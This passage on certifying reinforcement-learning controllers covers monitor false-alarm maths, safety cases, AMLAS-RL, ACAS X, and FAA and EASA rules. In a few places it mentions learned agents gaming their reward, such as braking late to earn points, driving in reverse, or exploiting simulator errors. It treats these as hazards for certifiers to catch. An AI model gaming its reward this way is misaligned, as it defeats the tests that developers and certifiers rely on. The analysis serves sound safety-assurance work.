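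The formula for an uncertain state has a more serious flaw. As printed, it averages the barriers before the central event over all states, averages the barriers after it separately, and multiplies the results. Suppose the floor has a 0.001 probability of being wet and the cart can't detect whether it is. The formula then gives about 0.00004 collisions per hour. Calculating the whole chain for each floor condition and then averaging gives 0.0015 per hour, about 40 times as many, because a wet floor weakens both barriers at once. A developer should use the second calculation.

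### The monitor's own errors

A monitor reduces risk only as far as its alarms are timely and its fallback works, and false alarms add some risk of their own. For one approach to a wall, the accident probability is

(1 − q)(p + f × r) + q[m × c + (1 − m) × u].

Here q is the probability of an unseen condition and p is the accident probability in normal conditions. A false alarm has probability f and causes an accident with probability r. In an unseen condition, the monitor fails to raise an alarm in time with probability m, and an accident then follows with probability c. If the alarm is timely, the accident probability is u.

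For example, let q = 0.001, p = 10⁻⁶, f = 0.05, r = 0.001, m = 0.1, c = 1 and u = 0.01. Without a monitor, the accident probability is about 0.001. With it, the probability falls to 0.00016, and false alarms account for almost a third of the remaining risk. Suppose the developers lower the monitor's threshold, which halves m to 0.05 but triples f to 0.15. The cart's accident probability then rises to 0.00021. A fallback with a low enough r would reverse this result, making the more sensitive monitor safer.

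With the original threshold, only about one alarm in 57 is genuine. Staff who have to restart the cart after the other 56 may well switch the monitor off.

Imrie and colleagues suggest fixing acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives when developers write the safety requirements, using an object detector as their example. For a monitor, a certifier should ask to see:

- the false-alarm rate per delivery or per hour, measured in normal service with the threshold that the machine will actually use
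- the miss rate for each type of fault separately, with late alarms counted as misses
- tests of the agent, monitor and fallback together, from the speeds and distances where time is shortest
- the sensors and models that the monitor shares with the agent, since one fault could disable both
- the response to a failure of the monitor itself
- new measurements after any retraining, because a new policy changes which readings are normal.

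The miss rate is the hardest of these to establish. For the wet floor, 29 independent test approaches, each with a timely alarm, would support a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Developers cannot run such tests for a condition that nobody has imagined. Haider and colleagues concede that their five disturbances stopped being truly unknown once they had defined them. The cautious value of m for unimagined conditions is 1, so the developers can claim a reduction in risk only for the types of fault they have tested.

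## The safety case: what is handed to the certifier

A safety case links claims to evidence so that the certifier can see how the list of hazards, the test logs and the monitor's miss rate fit together. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the cart stops in time on every dry floor". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as a test log or a brake measurement. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to justify the claim.

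Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the safety case to the nuclear industry of the 1950s (*Safety Cases*). In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard gave it a more formal structure, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. Readers need that structure because safety cases can be very long. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents (Sivakumar, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2024).

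Many developers therefore draw the argument as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Circles contain evidence, rounded boxes contain context such as the ODD, and a diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. For the cart, the top of the diagram might look like this in words:

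- Goal: on dry, level floors, with loads of up to 200 kg and speeds of up to 2 m/s, the cart hits something at more than 0.2 m/s in at most one approach in 1,000.
  - Subgoal: the agent brakes in time in the simulator. Evidence: 3,000 simulated approaches without contact.
  - Subgoal: the real cart stops at least as well as the simulated one. Evidence: measured stops with the heaviest load and the most worn brakes.
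  - Subgoal: the cart never drives onto a wet floor. No evidence yet.

The outline shows that the safety case leaves no allowance for wet floors, a problem that would be hard to find in 500 pages of text. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean approaches support a contact probability of at most 0.1%, which is the whole allowance in the top goal. The developers would therefore have to prove that the cart never meets a wet floor. If they instead reserve half the allowance for wet floors, they need about 6,000 clean approaches.

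### Tracing a hazard to a result

An inspector should be able to start from any hazard and find its failure condition, the range of conditions it applies to, a test and a result. The same links should lead back from any result to a hazard. Suppose the cart's owner wants to put version 14 of the policy into service, and the developers submit these two entries:

| | H-1: too close to stop | H-2: the load slides or tips |
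|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Contact at more than 0.2 m/s | The load leans by more than 5° |
| Environment range | Dry floor, b from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s², loads of up to 200 kg | Dry floor, loads up to 1.5 m tall |
| Test | 6,000 simulated approaches drawn from that range | 500 deliveries with a real cart and loads up to 0.6 m tall |
| Result | No contact | No load leaned by more than 5° |
| Simulator version | 4.2 | None |
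| Reward version | 7 | 7 |
| Policy version | 14 | 13 |

Both results are perfect, but the second doesn't support the claim about H-2. The loads in the test were too short, and the developers have since replaced the policy that drove the cart. An inspector can find both errors without knowing anything about neural networks.

The policy, simulator and reward versions matter for different reasons. A new policy may brake differently, so the old tests no longer apply to it. A new simulator may use a different braking formula. Changing the reward has no effect on a frozen policy, but an inspector needs the version used in training to know which behaviour was rewarded. For example, if version 6 deducted 50 points for contact, braking late to gain 1 point raised the average score as long as it led to contact in fewer than one run in 50. If version 7 deducts 100 points, the limit is one run in 100.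 File names are easy to mix up, so developers should also record each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If any weight in the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* also recommends recording why the developers chose each part of the reward and which traffic the training covered. It advises updating this record throughout a trial, because people who write it afterwards may have forgotten their reasons.

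The versions have to cover the whole machine. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend organising the safety case by hazard and having it cover the complete configuration. They describe a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misjudged the situation, and its planner pulled over when it should have stayed still. A safety case for the planner alone could have been written on the assumption that perception was correct, and so missed this failure.

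### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while developers train a machine-learning component. It was designed for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, which has six stages:

1. Safety scoping. The developers describe the system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet.
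2. Safety requirements. They translate these into terms that a reinforcement-learning engineer can work with.
3. Data management. They specify what the simulator must reproduce and write a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate team writes a verification plan.
4. Model learning. The developers design the reward, train one or more agents, run the internal tests and log their design choices.
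5. Model verification. The separate team tests the chosen agent.
6. Model deployment. The developers integrate the agent into the full system, test it in operational scenarios and log erroneous behaviour.

At each stage, the developers build an argument from a template and add it, with its evidence, to the safety case. If a requirement isn't met, they return to an earlier stage.

The third stage differs most from the original method, in which developers collect data sets for training and testing. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data, so the plans replace those data sets. The four criteria for good data still apply. Accuracy and completeness require the simulator to match the real dynamics and operating conditions, as mentioned earlier. Relevance means that simulated inputs should match those of the deployed system, and balance means that training should return to important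 states often enough.

The developers can't see the verification plan while they work, so they can't tune the agent to the tests in it. This protection weakens after a failed verification, because the developers then learn where the agent did badly. The separate team should therefore prepare new tests for the next attempt.

### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal. Eight unsafe zones may harm its cargo, and a collision with the single obstacle ends the mission. The agent receives 48 distance readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speed of each wheel. The battery lasts 250 time steps. There are three safety requirements:

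- SR1: the vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The agent trained for 500 episodes with every object at a random position. An episode could last 500 steps, twice the battery's life, to encourage exploration. The developers then ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran another 500, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a Markov chain for model checking.

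| | Required | Internal tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones per mission | At most 20 steps in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle had an average of 161 units of energy left after successful internal trials. The developers took their results as a pass and handed the agent over, but it failed SR1 and SR2 near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to revise all three plans, so the example never reaches deployment. They do describe what they would look for there, such as whether an agent might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger the cargo without lowering the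 reward.

This shows why verification needs its own plan. If the developers had run only their random trials, the vehicle would have been deployed.

### Reading the example as an inspector

An inspector who received this example as a real submission would have to send it back for further reasons.

The formulas for model checking contradict the definitions that precede them. The definitions assign 2 to a collision and 3 to arrival at the goal, but formula C1 requires state 2 with a probability of at least 0.6, and C2 allows state 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. Read literally, these formulas require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of its missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The exposure formula likewise counts time in unsafe zones until state 2, a collision. The results make sense only with the labels swapped, so this is probably a misprint. An inspector would still need the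 file that the model checker used. That file should also define arrival as coming within some radius of the goal, because the printed definition requires a distance of exactly zero.

The printed reward has a similar error. It subtracts a cost from the progress towards the goal, but the costs are negative (−0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision), so the vehicle would gain 10 points for each crash. An agent trained that way would probably crash much more often than this one did, so the program presumably had the correct sign.

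One result can't be a simple percentage of trials, since 7.56% of 1,000 trials is 75.6 collisions.

The requirements are ambiguous. As originally worded, SR3 requires no collision "with probability of 0.1", which could mean that the vehicle has to avoid the obstacle only one time in ten. SR1 doesn't specify which starting positions its probability covers. A lower rate near the obstacle doesn't necessarily violate SR1 if it covers random positions, but that rate is the one that matters if the real vehicle always leaves from a dock beside a pillar.

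The number of trials is also too small for such a narrow margin. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. If the measured rate stayed at 60.2%, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60% would take about 160,000 trials. Improving the agent would be more practical, since about 626 successes in 1,000 would be enough.

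The same caution applies to the failure near the obstacle. With 144 successes in 250 trials, the interval is about 51% to 64%, so the true rate there may be above 60%. Chance could easily account for the difference from the general trials. SR3 is in doubt there too, because 19 collisions in 250 trials are compatible with a rate of up to about 12%. The random trials do support SR3, because their intervals stay below 10%.

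SR2 limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the table contains only averages. If four missions in five spend 5 steps there and the fifth spends 60, the average is 16, even though one mission in five spends three times the limit. A collision can also lower the average by ending the mission early. The average near the obstacle was 23.48 steps, so at least one of those missions must have violated SR2.

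The largest omission is what happened in the missions that neither succeeded nor ended in a collision. In the internal trials, about 60% reached the goal and 8% collided, so the other 32% must have run out of energy. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 energy units on average, which suggests that the vehicle often gets stuck or drives in circles. If it stops inside an unsafe zone, the trial and its count of time steps end, but the cargo is still there and somebody has to fetch the vehicle.

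Finally, Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. That is acceptable in an illustration, and they plan a demonstration with a physical robot, but a certifier would need measurements of the simulator's accuracy. The model-checking results don't provide that evidence, because their transition probabilities come from trials in the same simulator.

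A corrected file would contain:

- requirements that state the starting positions they cover, the permitted share of missions with more than 20 steps of exposure, and the maximum collision rate
- formulas with the goal and the collision the right way round, a radius for arrival, and exposure counted to the end of each mission
- the reward exactly as the program calculated it, with checksums for the reward, the simulator and the policy
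- the number of missions that ended in each way, including those that ran out of energy, with confidence intervals
- the share of missions that exceeded 20 steps, and the longest exposure
- a comparison of the simulator with a real vehicle.

The conclusion would still be that this agent isn't ready. The developers could retrain it, or they could exclude starts near obstacles from the ODD, but something other than the policy would have to enforce that exclusion.

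### Other published cases

Bragg and Habli's GSN diagram starts with the top-level claim of acceptable safety and divides it into the three claims described earlier, about the present configuration, reconfiguration and entry into a fail-safe state, and a fourth, that the fail-safe state is itself safe. If the policy is frozen, the claim about reconfiguration does not apply until the next retraining. The claim about entering the fail-safe state is easy to forget, but hard braking can tip a tall load even if the cart is safe once stopped. The diagram is only an outline for a safety case until there is evidence for these claims.

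Sivakumar's safety case is much more complete. It covers a small model car, the Quanser QCar, with an agent that learned to cross an intersection without traffic lights. Real safety cases are often confidential, and she wrote this one partly so that other researchers had an example to study. The case contains ten documents and three arguments. She wrote it for a finished system, so it leaves out the AMLAS stages for data, learning and verification.

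The system requirements do not fully cover the hazard analysis's two safety goals, which are to prevent collisions and to prevent unintended acceleration. They require the car to slow down if it detects a possible collision and not to cross while another car is in the way. Neither requirement rules out unintended acceleration on an empty road. Sivakumar treats both goals as ways to avoid other cars, but a car that accelerates unintentionally can also hit a wall.

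The evidence is thin as well. The car must avoid collisions at least 96% of the time and perform as expected in every situation within its operating environment. The safety case supports both requirements with published results from four scenarios, all without a collision. If each scenario counts as one run, the true collision rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Supporting the 96% figure at that confidence would take 74 independent crossings without a collision. The second requirement covers 3,000 combinations, because each of three other cars can follow one of two policies at one of five speeds, and the agent's car can go left, right or straight on.

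The air traffic control example is a teaching case with an imaginary live-traffic trial. It includes discussion questions, suggested arguments and a list of techniques that could supply evidence. Its main claim concerns whether people can understand the agent's behaviour.

The case study states that the learned agent has completed Machine Basic Training, an assessment based on the British course for new controllers. But the cited paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), reports using that assessment on two other agents, one with hand-written rules (Hawk) and one that optimises flight paths (Falcon). Neither was trained by reinforcement learning, and both received an unsatisfactory grade for safety. One of the case study's discussion questions is whether the learned agent should take this assessment at all.

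The assessment is a good model for evidence. Agents control simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that the agents' developers haven't seen. Instructors write a report on each exercise, and a certified assessor decides the final grades. After its developers revised it, Hawk passed in controlling, planning and coordination, but failed again on safety.

No aircraft came closer than the permitted minimum in any exercise, so a program that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score. The assessor still recorded one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the wind or the pilot's reaction time.

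### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. One objection to safety cases is that people who must write such an argument will look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. The certifier, who reads their reasoning first, may then adopt their point of view.

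The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, recalls that contractors produced a large amount of paper for its safety case, which said the aircraft was safe but "missed obvious risks". He concluded that safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

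Some defenders dispute how serious the problem is. Ladkin (2014), in an email discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, but he offered no evidence that they don't. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes Leveson's paper, which cites much higher accident rates in some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil. Comparing industries can't settle the matter, because offshore drilling is dangerous for many other reasons.

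Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern and that there is little good evidence that safety cases help. They add that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. This seems the fairest summary of the research. Without a safety case, developers would still choose which tests to run and report, and the certifier would know less about why.

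A more useful reply is to change how people write the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence. Developers and reviewers record specific reasons why a claim might be false, called defeaters, and try to resolve them. For the claim that the cart stops in time on every floor in the ODD, a defeater might be "rain blows into the loading bay". The developers can test the cart there, keep it out of the bay, or leave the doubt in the file with an estimate of its size. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for defeaters in systems with learned components, which may help people who struggle to think of their own.

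In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) build their framework, SAFE-RL, around questions because they worry that ordinary safety cases reinforce bias. Developers divide each goal into subgoals, ask questions about them and link the answers to evidence. The framework's three examples are learned components for small drones. The question "On which floors has the cart failed to stop?" is harder to answer with a selection of good results than the instruction "Show that the cart stops", but developers may still fail to ask about floors.

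Calculating confidence can also counter a false sense of security. Suppose the top goal depends on five subgoals, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. In the worst case, the five doubts of 5% add up, and the assessor can be only 75% confident that all five are true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a method for calculating confidence from the way an argument divides its claims. The result depends on the assessor's confidence in each part, which will be too high if the assessor has overlooked the wet floor.

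Training may also help. In *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report less confirmation bias after training, though in risk analysts who do similar work rather than in certifiers of learned controllers.

None of these remedies is as convincing as a test that the system could fail. *Probative Blindness* describes safety work that increases people's confidence more than their knowledge. The vehicle's trials near the obstacle did the opposite, because they changed the verdict. Four successful crossings by the QCar could hardly have changed a verdict, since the results were already known when Sivakumar wrote the requirements. A certifier can therefore ask when the developers wrote each requirement and test, and whether anyone had already seen the results. The certifier can also ask for the frozen policy and the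 simulator, and choose some of the starting states.

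## What certifiers have accepted and what current rules require

The closest precedent for certifying a learned controller is ACAS X, which warns pilots that another aircraft is too close and tells them whether to climb or descend. Engineers computed its decisions from an MDP instead of writing them as rules. Standards bodies in the US and Europe published a joint standard for the airliner version in 2018, and the FAA has since issued an order under which manufacturers can apply for equipment approval.

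### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is mandatory on large airliners and uses hand-written rules. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close, it models a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation.

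*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) illustrates the weakness of this approach with the 2002 collision over Überlingen. One pilot obeyed TCAS and descended. The other should have climbed, but descended because an air traffic controller had told him to. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the first pilot, but its rules didn't allow for that situation.

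ACAS X starts from probabilities. Its states describe the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and an adequate model may need as many as 10 million of them. The actions are to stay silent or to issue an advisory, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". A near mid-air collision has a very high cost, while an advisory has a low one, with extra costs for reversing or strengthening it later. The lowest expected cost J that is achievable from a state s is

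J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ],

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The computer begins at the moment of potential collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one time step at a time. In 2012, this took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for an advisory. If the probability of a near mid-air collision is 0.4% without an advisory and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 0.004 without the advisory and 0.011 with it, so the system stays silent. If the probabilities rise to 6% and 0.5%, the expected penalties are 0.06 and 0.015, so the system alerts the pilot. With these penalties, an advisory is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability by more than one percentage point.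 The cart's agent faced the same kind of trade-off when it gained a point by braking late, but a team of experts checked the results of the ACAS X trade-off and retuned it over six rounds of tests.

ACAS X, like the reactor agent, can inherit an assumption from its model. Plots of a simplified version of the table show no new advisories in the last 5 seconds before a potential collision, because the simplified model assumes that pilots take exactly 5 seconds to respond. Some real pilots react faster, so a late advisory could save lives. The model behind the actual system therefore assigns probabilities to many different delays. Training an agent in a simulator with a fixed delay would likewise give it no incentive to issue late warnings.

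### The failure condition and the risk ratio

The failure condition is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. This definition is precise enough for a program to check, but the program needs frequent position readings. Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close about 2,025 feet every second, so they spend at most half a second within 500 feet of each other. A log with one reading per second would miss at least half of these events unless the program calculated the positions between readings.

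Near mid-air collisions are too rare for radar recordings alone to provide enough examples. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe four sources of test scenarios:

- recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert
- an encounter model, which generates new encounters with the same statistics as a large set of US radar data
- models of particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, with pilot and controller errors added
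- stress tests with encounters more extreme than any in the recordings.

The developers therefore optimised the table in one environment model and tested it against others. Developers of learned controllers should do the same, because an agent that exploits an error in its training simulator is less likely to succeed in a simulator without that error.

The safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Kochenderfer and colleagues report 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS. They give the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another. From the two ratios, the risk under ACAS X is 54% of the risk under TCAS, a reduction of about 46%. They also report 40% fewer alerts overall, although the counts in their chart support a reduction of at most a third.

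ACAS X did worse than TCAS in one category, approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 10,363 advisories compared with 7,580 from TCAS. The developers had left these approaches out of the optimisation model because aircraft on them fly close together without much danger. The omission led to unnecessary alerts, which the developers noticed because their tests included these approaches.

A risk ratio does not show how much of the remaining risk the system failed to remove and how much it caused. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 48 do so with it. All 48 may be encounters that the system failed to resolve, or it may have failed to resolve 30 and caused the other 18 by telling a pilot to climb into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely. A certifier should ask for the unresolved and caused collisions to be counted separately.

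The ratio also doesn't give a rate per flight hour, which depends on how often aircraft get into such encounters. The ratio suits a protective system that can be switched off for comparison. For the warehouse cart, it could measure the benefit of an action filter or an emergency brake, but not the agent's own safety, because the cart doesn't move without the agent.

### Formal verification of ACAS X

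Once the table is fixed, the system and its traffic model form a Markov chain, so a program can calculate the probability of a near mid-air collision without sampling encounters. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) uses this approach to evaluate safety and operational suitability. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou) also studies synthesis, which computes a decision rule from a model and a set of requirements. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found shortcomings in the standard tools for probabilistic analysis. Both papers' results apply to the real airspace only to the extent that the model's probabilities are accurate.

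ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, has tables so large that researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them in much less memory, which led to a different kind of verification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) names Reluplex as the first solver of its type built specifically for deep neural networks. Researchers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One property might be that the network never advises a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left. Like the exact methods described earlier, the solver considers which neurons are active, but it examines both the active and inactive cases for a neuron only when necessary. If it finds no input that violates the property, the property holds for the whole input range.

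A proof of this kind covers one decision at a time. It can show that the network never commands a turn towards an aircraft on the left, but a sequence of individually sensible turns may still end in a collision. To rule that out, an analyst also needs a model of how both aircraft move.

### Why ACAS X is only a partial precedent

Dynamic programming calculates a decision for every state in the grid, however rare. An agent that learns by trial and error gets little practice in rare states, so it may act badly there even if the simulator is perfect. The developers of ACAS X didn't have this problem because they used dynamic programming, but they still had to worry about conditions missing from the model, as the parallel approaches showed.

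The resulting table is also easier to examine than a neural network. A program can check all 10 million entries against a rule, whereas a network tested at 10 million points may still behave differently between them. The table doesn't fully determine how ACAS X behaves, because the system has only an estimate of the current state and has to combine entries for several possible states. But a certifier can examine that calculation separately.

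ACAS X advises a pilot, who may see that the advice is wrong, and it is needed only after air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. A learned autopilot acts continuously and may have nobody watching it, and its developers may lack anything like the large set of radar data behind the US encounter model.

Developers whose problem is small enough could use a table. If the cart's gap is divided into 5 cm steps up to 10 m and its speed into steps of 0.05 m/s up to 2 m/s, there are about 8,000 states. Dynamic programming would solve this problem in moments, and a program could check every entry in the table. This approach would be infeasible for the trillion states mentioned earlier, which result from 12 variables of ten values each.

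### The FAA's first neural network

The FAA has approved a method for showing that one airborne neural network complies with the agency's rules, in a case with much lower stakes. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Cofer works for Collins, so the paper is partly the applicant's own account.

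The function has development assurance level D, which corresponds to minor failure conditions. The levels run from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for items whose failure would not affect safety. Collins submitted a paper describing the network's design, operational design domain, training data, training process and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA usually uses to settle a new question in a single project.

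Like the ACAS Xu networks, the network in this case imitates an algorithm, so testers can compare its answer with the right one for any input they choose. Most reinforcement-learning controllers have no such algorithm behind them. Nobody has a list of correct commands for the cart's agent, for example, so testers have to run a simulator, and they can observe only whether the cart eventually stops in time.

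The case is still a useful example of how to start. The FAA wants to introduce AI in small steps, beginning with less critical functions, and suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. A learned controller that recommends cruise altitudes would fit this plan far better than one that lands the aircraft. However, an agreement about one advisory function may be of little help to the next applicant if their function is different.

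Bezzecchi and colleagues also explain why a standard test for aviation software doesn't help with neural networks. Testers normally measure which parts of a program their tests have run, because code that never ran may contain an undiscovered error. In a neural network, every input passes through all the neurons, so a single test, such as one approach by the cart on a dry floor, can achieve 100% coverage.

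### Europe's rules for aviation

EASA prefers to publish general guidance before it approves applications. It is now working on a proposal for rules, which AVweb reported on in September 2026, and a concept paper that explores what future rules might contain. WG-114, a working group of the industry body EUROCAE, is writing a technical standard with EUROCAE's American counterpart, SAE.

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
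|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI | Published on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's replies were still pending in September | Not addressed in the guidance it builds on |
| Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper | Published on 3 June 2026. Comments closed on 12 August | Included, but not binding |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the technical standard | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Not included. A gap analysis is due on 30 June 2027 |

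Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the proposed rules turn the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, into technical guidance for aviation. EASA based this rulemaking on the previous issue of its concept paper, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. That issue didn't yet address reinforcement learning. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. AVweb expects the second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

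The technical standard begins with offline supervised learning. A gap analysis identifies what a standard would need to cover something new, so developers of learned controllers will still have to wait for the standard itself, even if EUROCAE publishes the analysis on time.

Proposed Issue 03 is the most relevant of the three documents, though EASA's consultation page lists no final version. It extends the guidance to what EASA calls Level 3, where the AI has full authority to decide and act. A person may supervise from a distance or, at the highest sub-level, play no part. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the proposal's opening chapters, describes several ideas that would affect a learned controller.

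One is that the evidence should cover what the system learned from. Developers would have to show that the training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative, and that the model can handle situations it did not encounter in training. For reinforcement learning, "scenarios" presumably includes simulated runs. The cart's developers would then have to justify the starting positions, floors and loads they simulate as carefully as other developers justify a set of labelled images. The reward needs similar scrutiny, because representative floors won't help if the agent is rewarded for braking late.

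Another idea is to give credit for a net safety benefit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could receive an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. ACAS X shows how a developer might measure this benefit, by running the same encounters with and without the system. The comparison has to include any harm the system causes, and its reliability depends on the encounter model. A learned controller might look beneficial because its simulator overrepresents situations it handles well.

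The concept paper also proposes "delegated oversight" for systems that no person watches, in which an independent system would monitor the AI as a person would. This resembles the action filters and monitors described earlier and raises the same questions about shared sensors, late alarms and safe fallbacks.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and no learned items at assurance levels A or B. These limits exclude reinforcement-learning controllers at any level, and would exclude the most safety-critical ones even if EASA accepted the training method. EASA can still set special conditions for individual projects, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first such approvals by the end of 2025. An applicant with a reinforcement-learning controller would also have to ask for an exception to the limit on training methods.

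Some existing objectives would apply to such an applicant with little change. For instance, developers must show that moving a trained model to the onboard computer doesn't degrade its behaviour. Suppose the cart's policy begins full braking when the gap falls below 2.2 m. The policy passed every test on the training computer, which didn't round the gap, but the onboard computer rounds it to the nearest 10 cm. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s with a true gap of 2.16 m, the onboard computer rounds the gap to 2.2 m and the cart coasts for one more step. It then starts braking at 1.96 m, too late to stop.

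EASA asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Such bounds usually assume that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. A controller's actions partly determine its later inputs, so a bound calculated from one policy's runs may not hold for another policy.

### TU Delft's graded requirements

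Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, wrote a proposal specifically for reinforcement learning. They work at Delft University of Technology and describe it as a starting point for regulators to extend. An application receives one of four levels, based on how bad the worst foreseeable outcome is and how much authority the learned part has:

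- Level A: catastrophic, with the potential for many deaths
- Level B: hazardous, with the potential for deaths
- Level C: major, with injuries to a few people or less efficient operations
- Level D: minor, with a loss of safety margin that a human operator can make up for.

The requirements are cumulative, so an applicant at Level A must also meet those for Levels B, C and D. If the level is in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher one. The evidence covers the learning algorithm, the environment, the agent, the actions, hazard and risk modelling, and updates to the model.

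Applicants must justify their choice of algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish methods that store a value for each state in a table from those that approximate the values, usually with a neural network. Tables are easier to explain and predict but work only for small problems. The cart's 8,000 states would fit in a table, so its developers would need a good reason to use a network. This rule seems sensible, because it makes developers justify choosing a method that is harder to explain and predict.

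In the area of actions, the agent must not give a forbidden command, and a series of permitted commands must not lead to an undesirable state. A certifier who checked only for forbidden commands would pass a cart that reaches an undesirable state by coasting too many times, since coasting is permitted.

Ribeiro and colleagues agree with the FAA that a retrained policy in a safety-critical area needs a new approval. This is expensive for developers who retrain often, but automating the simulated tests could reduce the cost.

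Using autonomy to set the level is harder to defend in practice. An advisory system needs less evidence only if the person who approves each action has enough time and information to catch mistakes. By the British regulator's figures, a supervisor typically reduces the risk only by a factor of ten. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough on its own. A certifier should ask for tests of the person and the system together before accepting a lower level.

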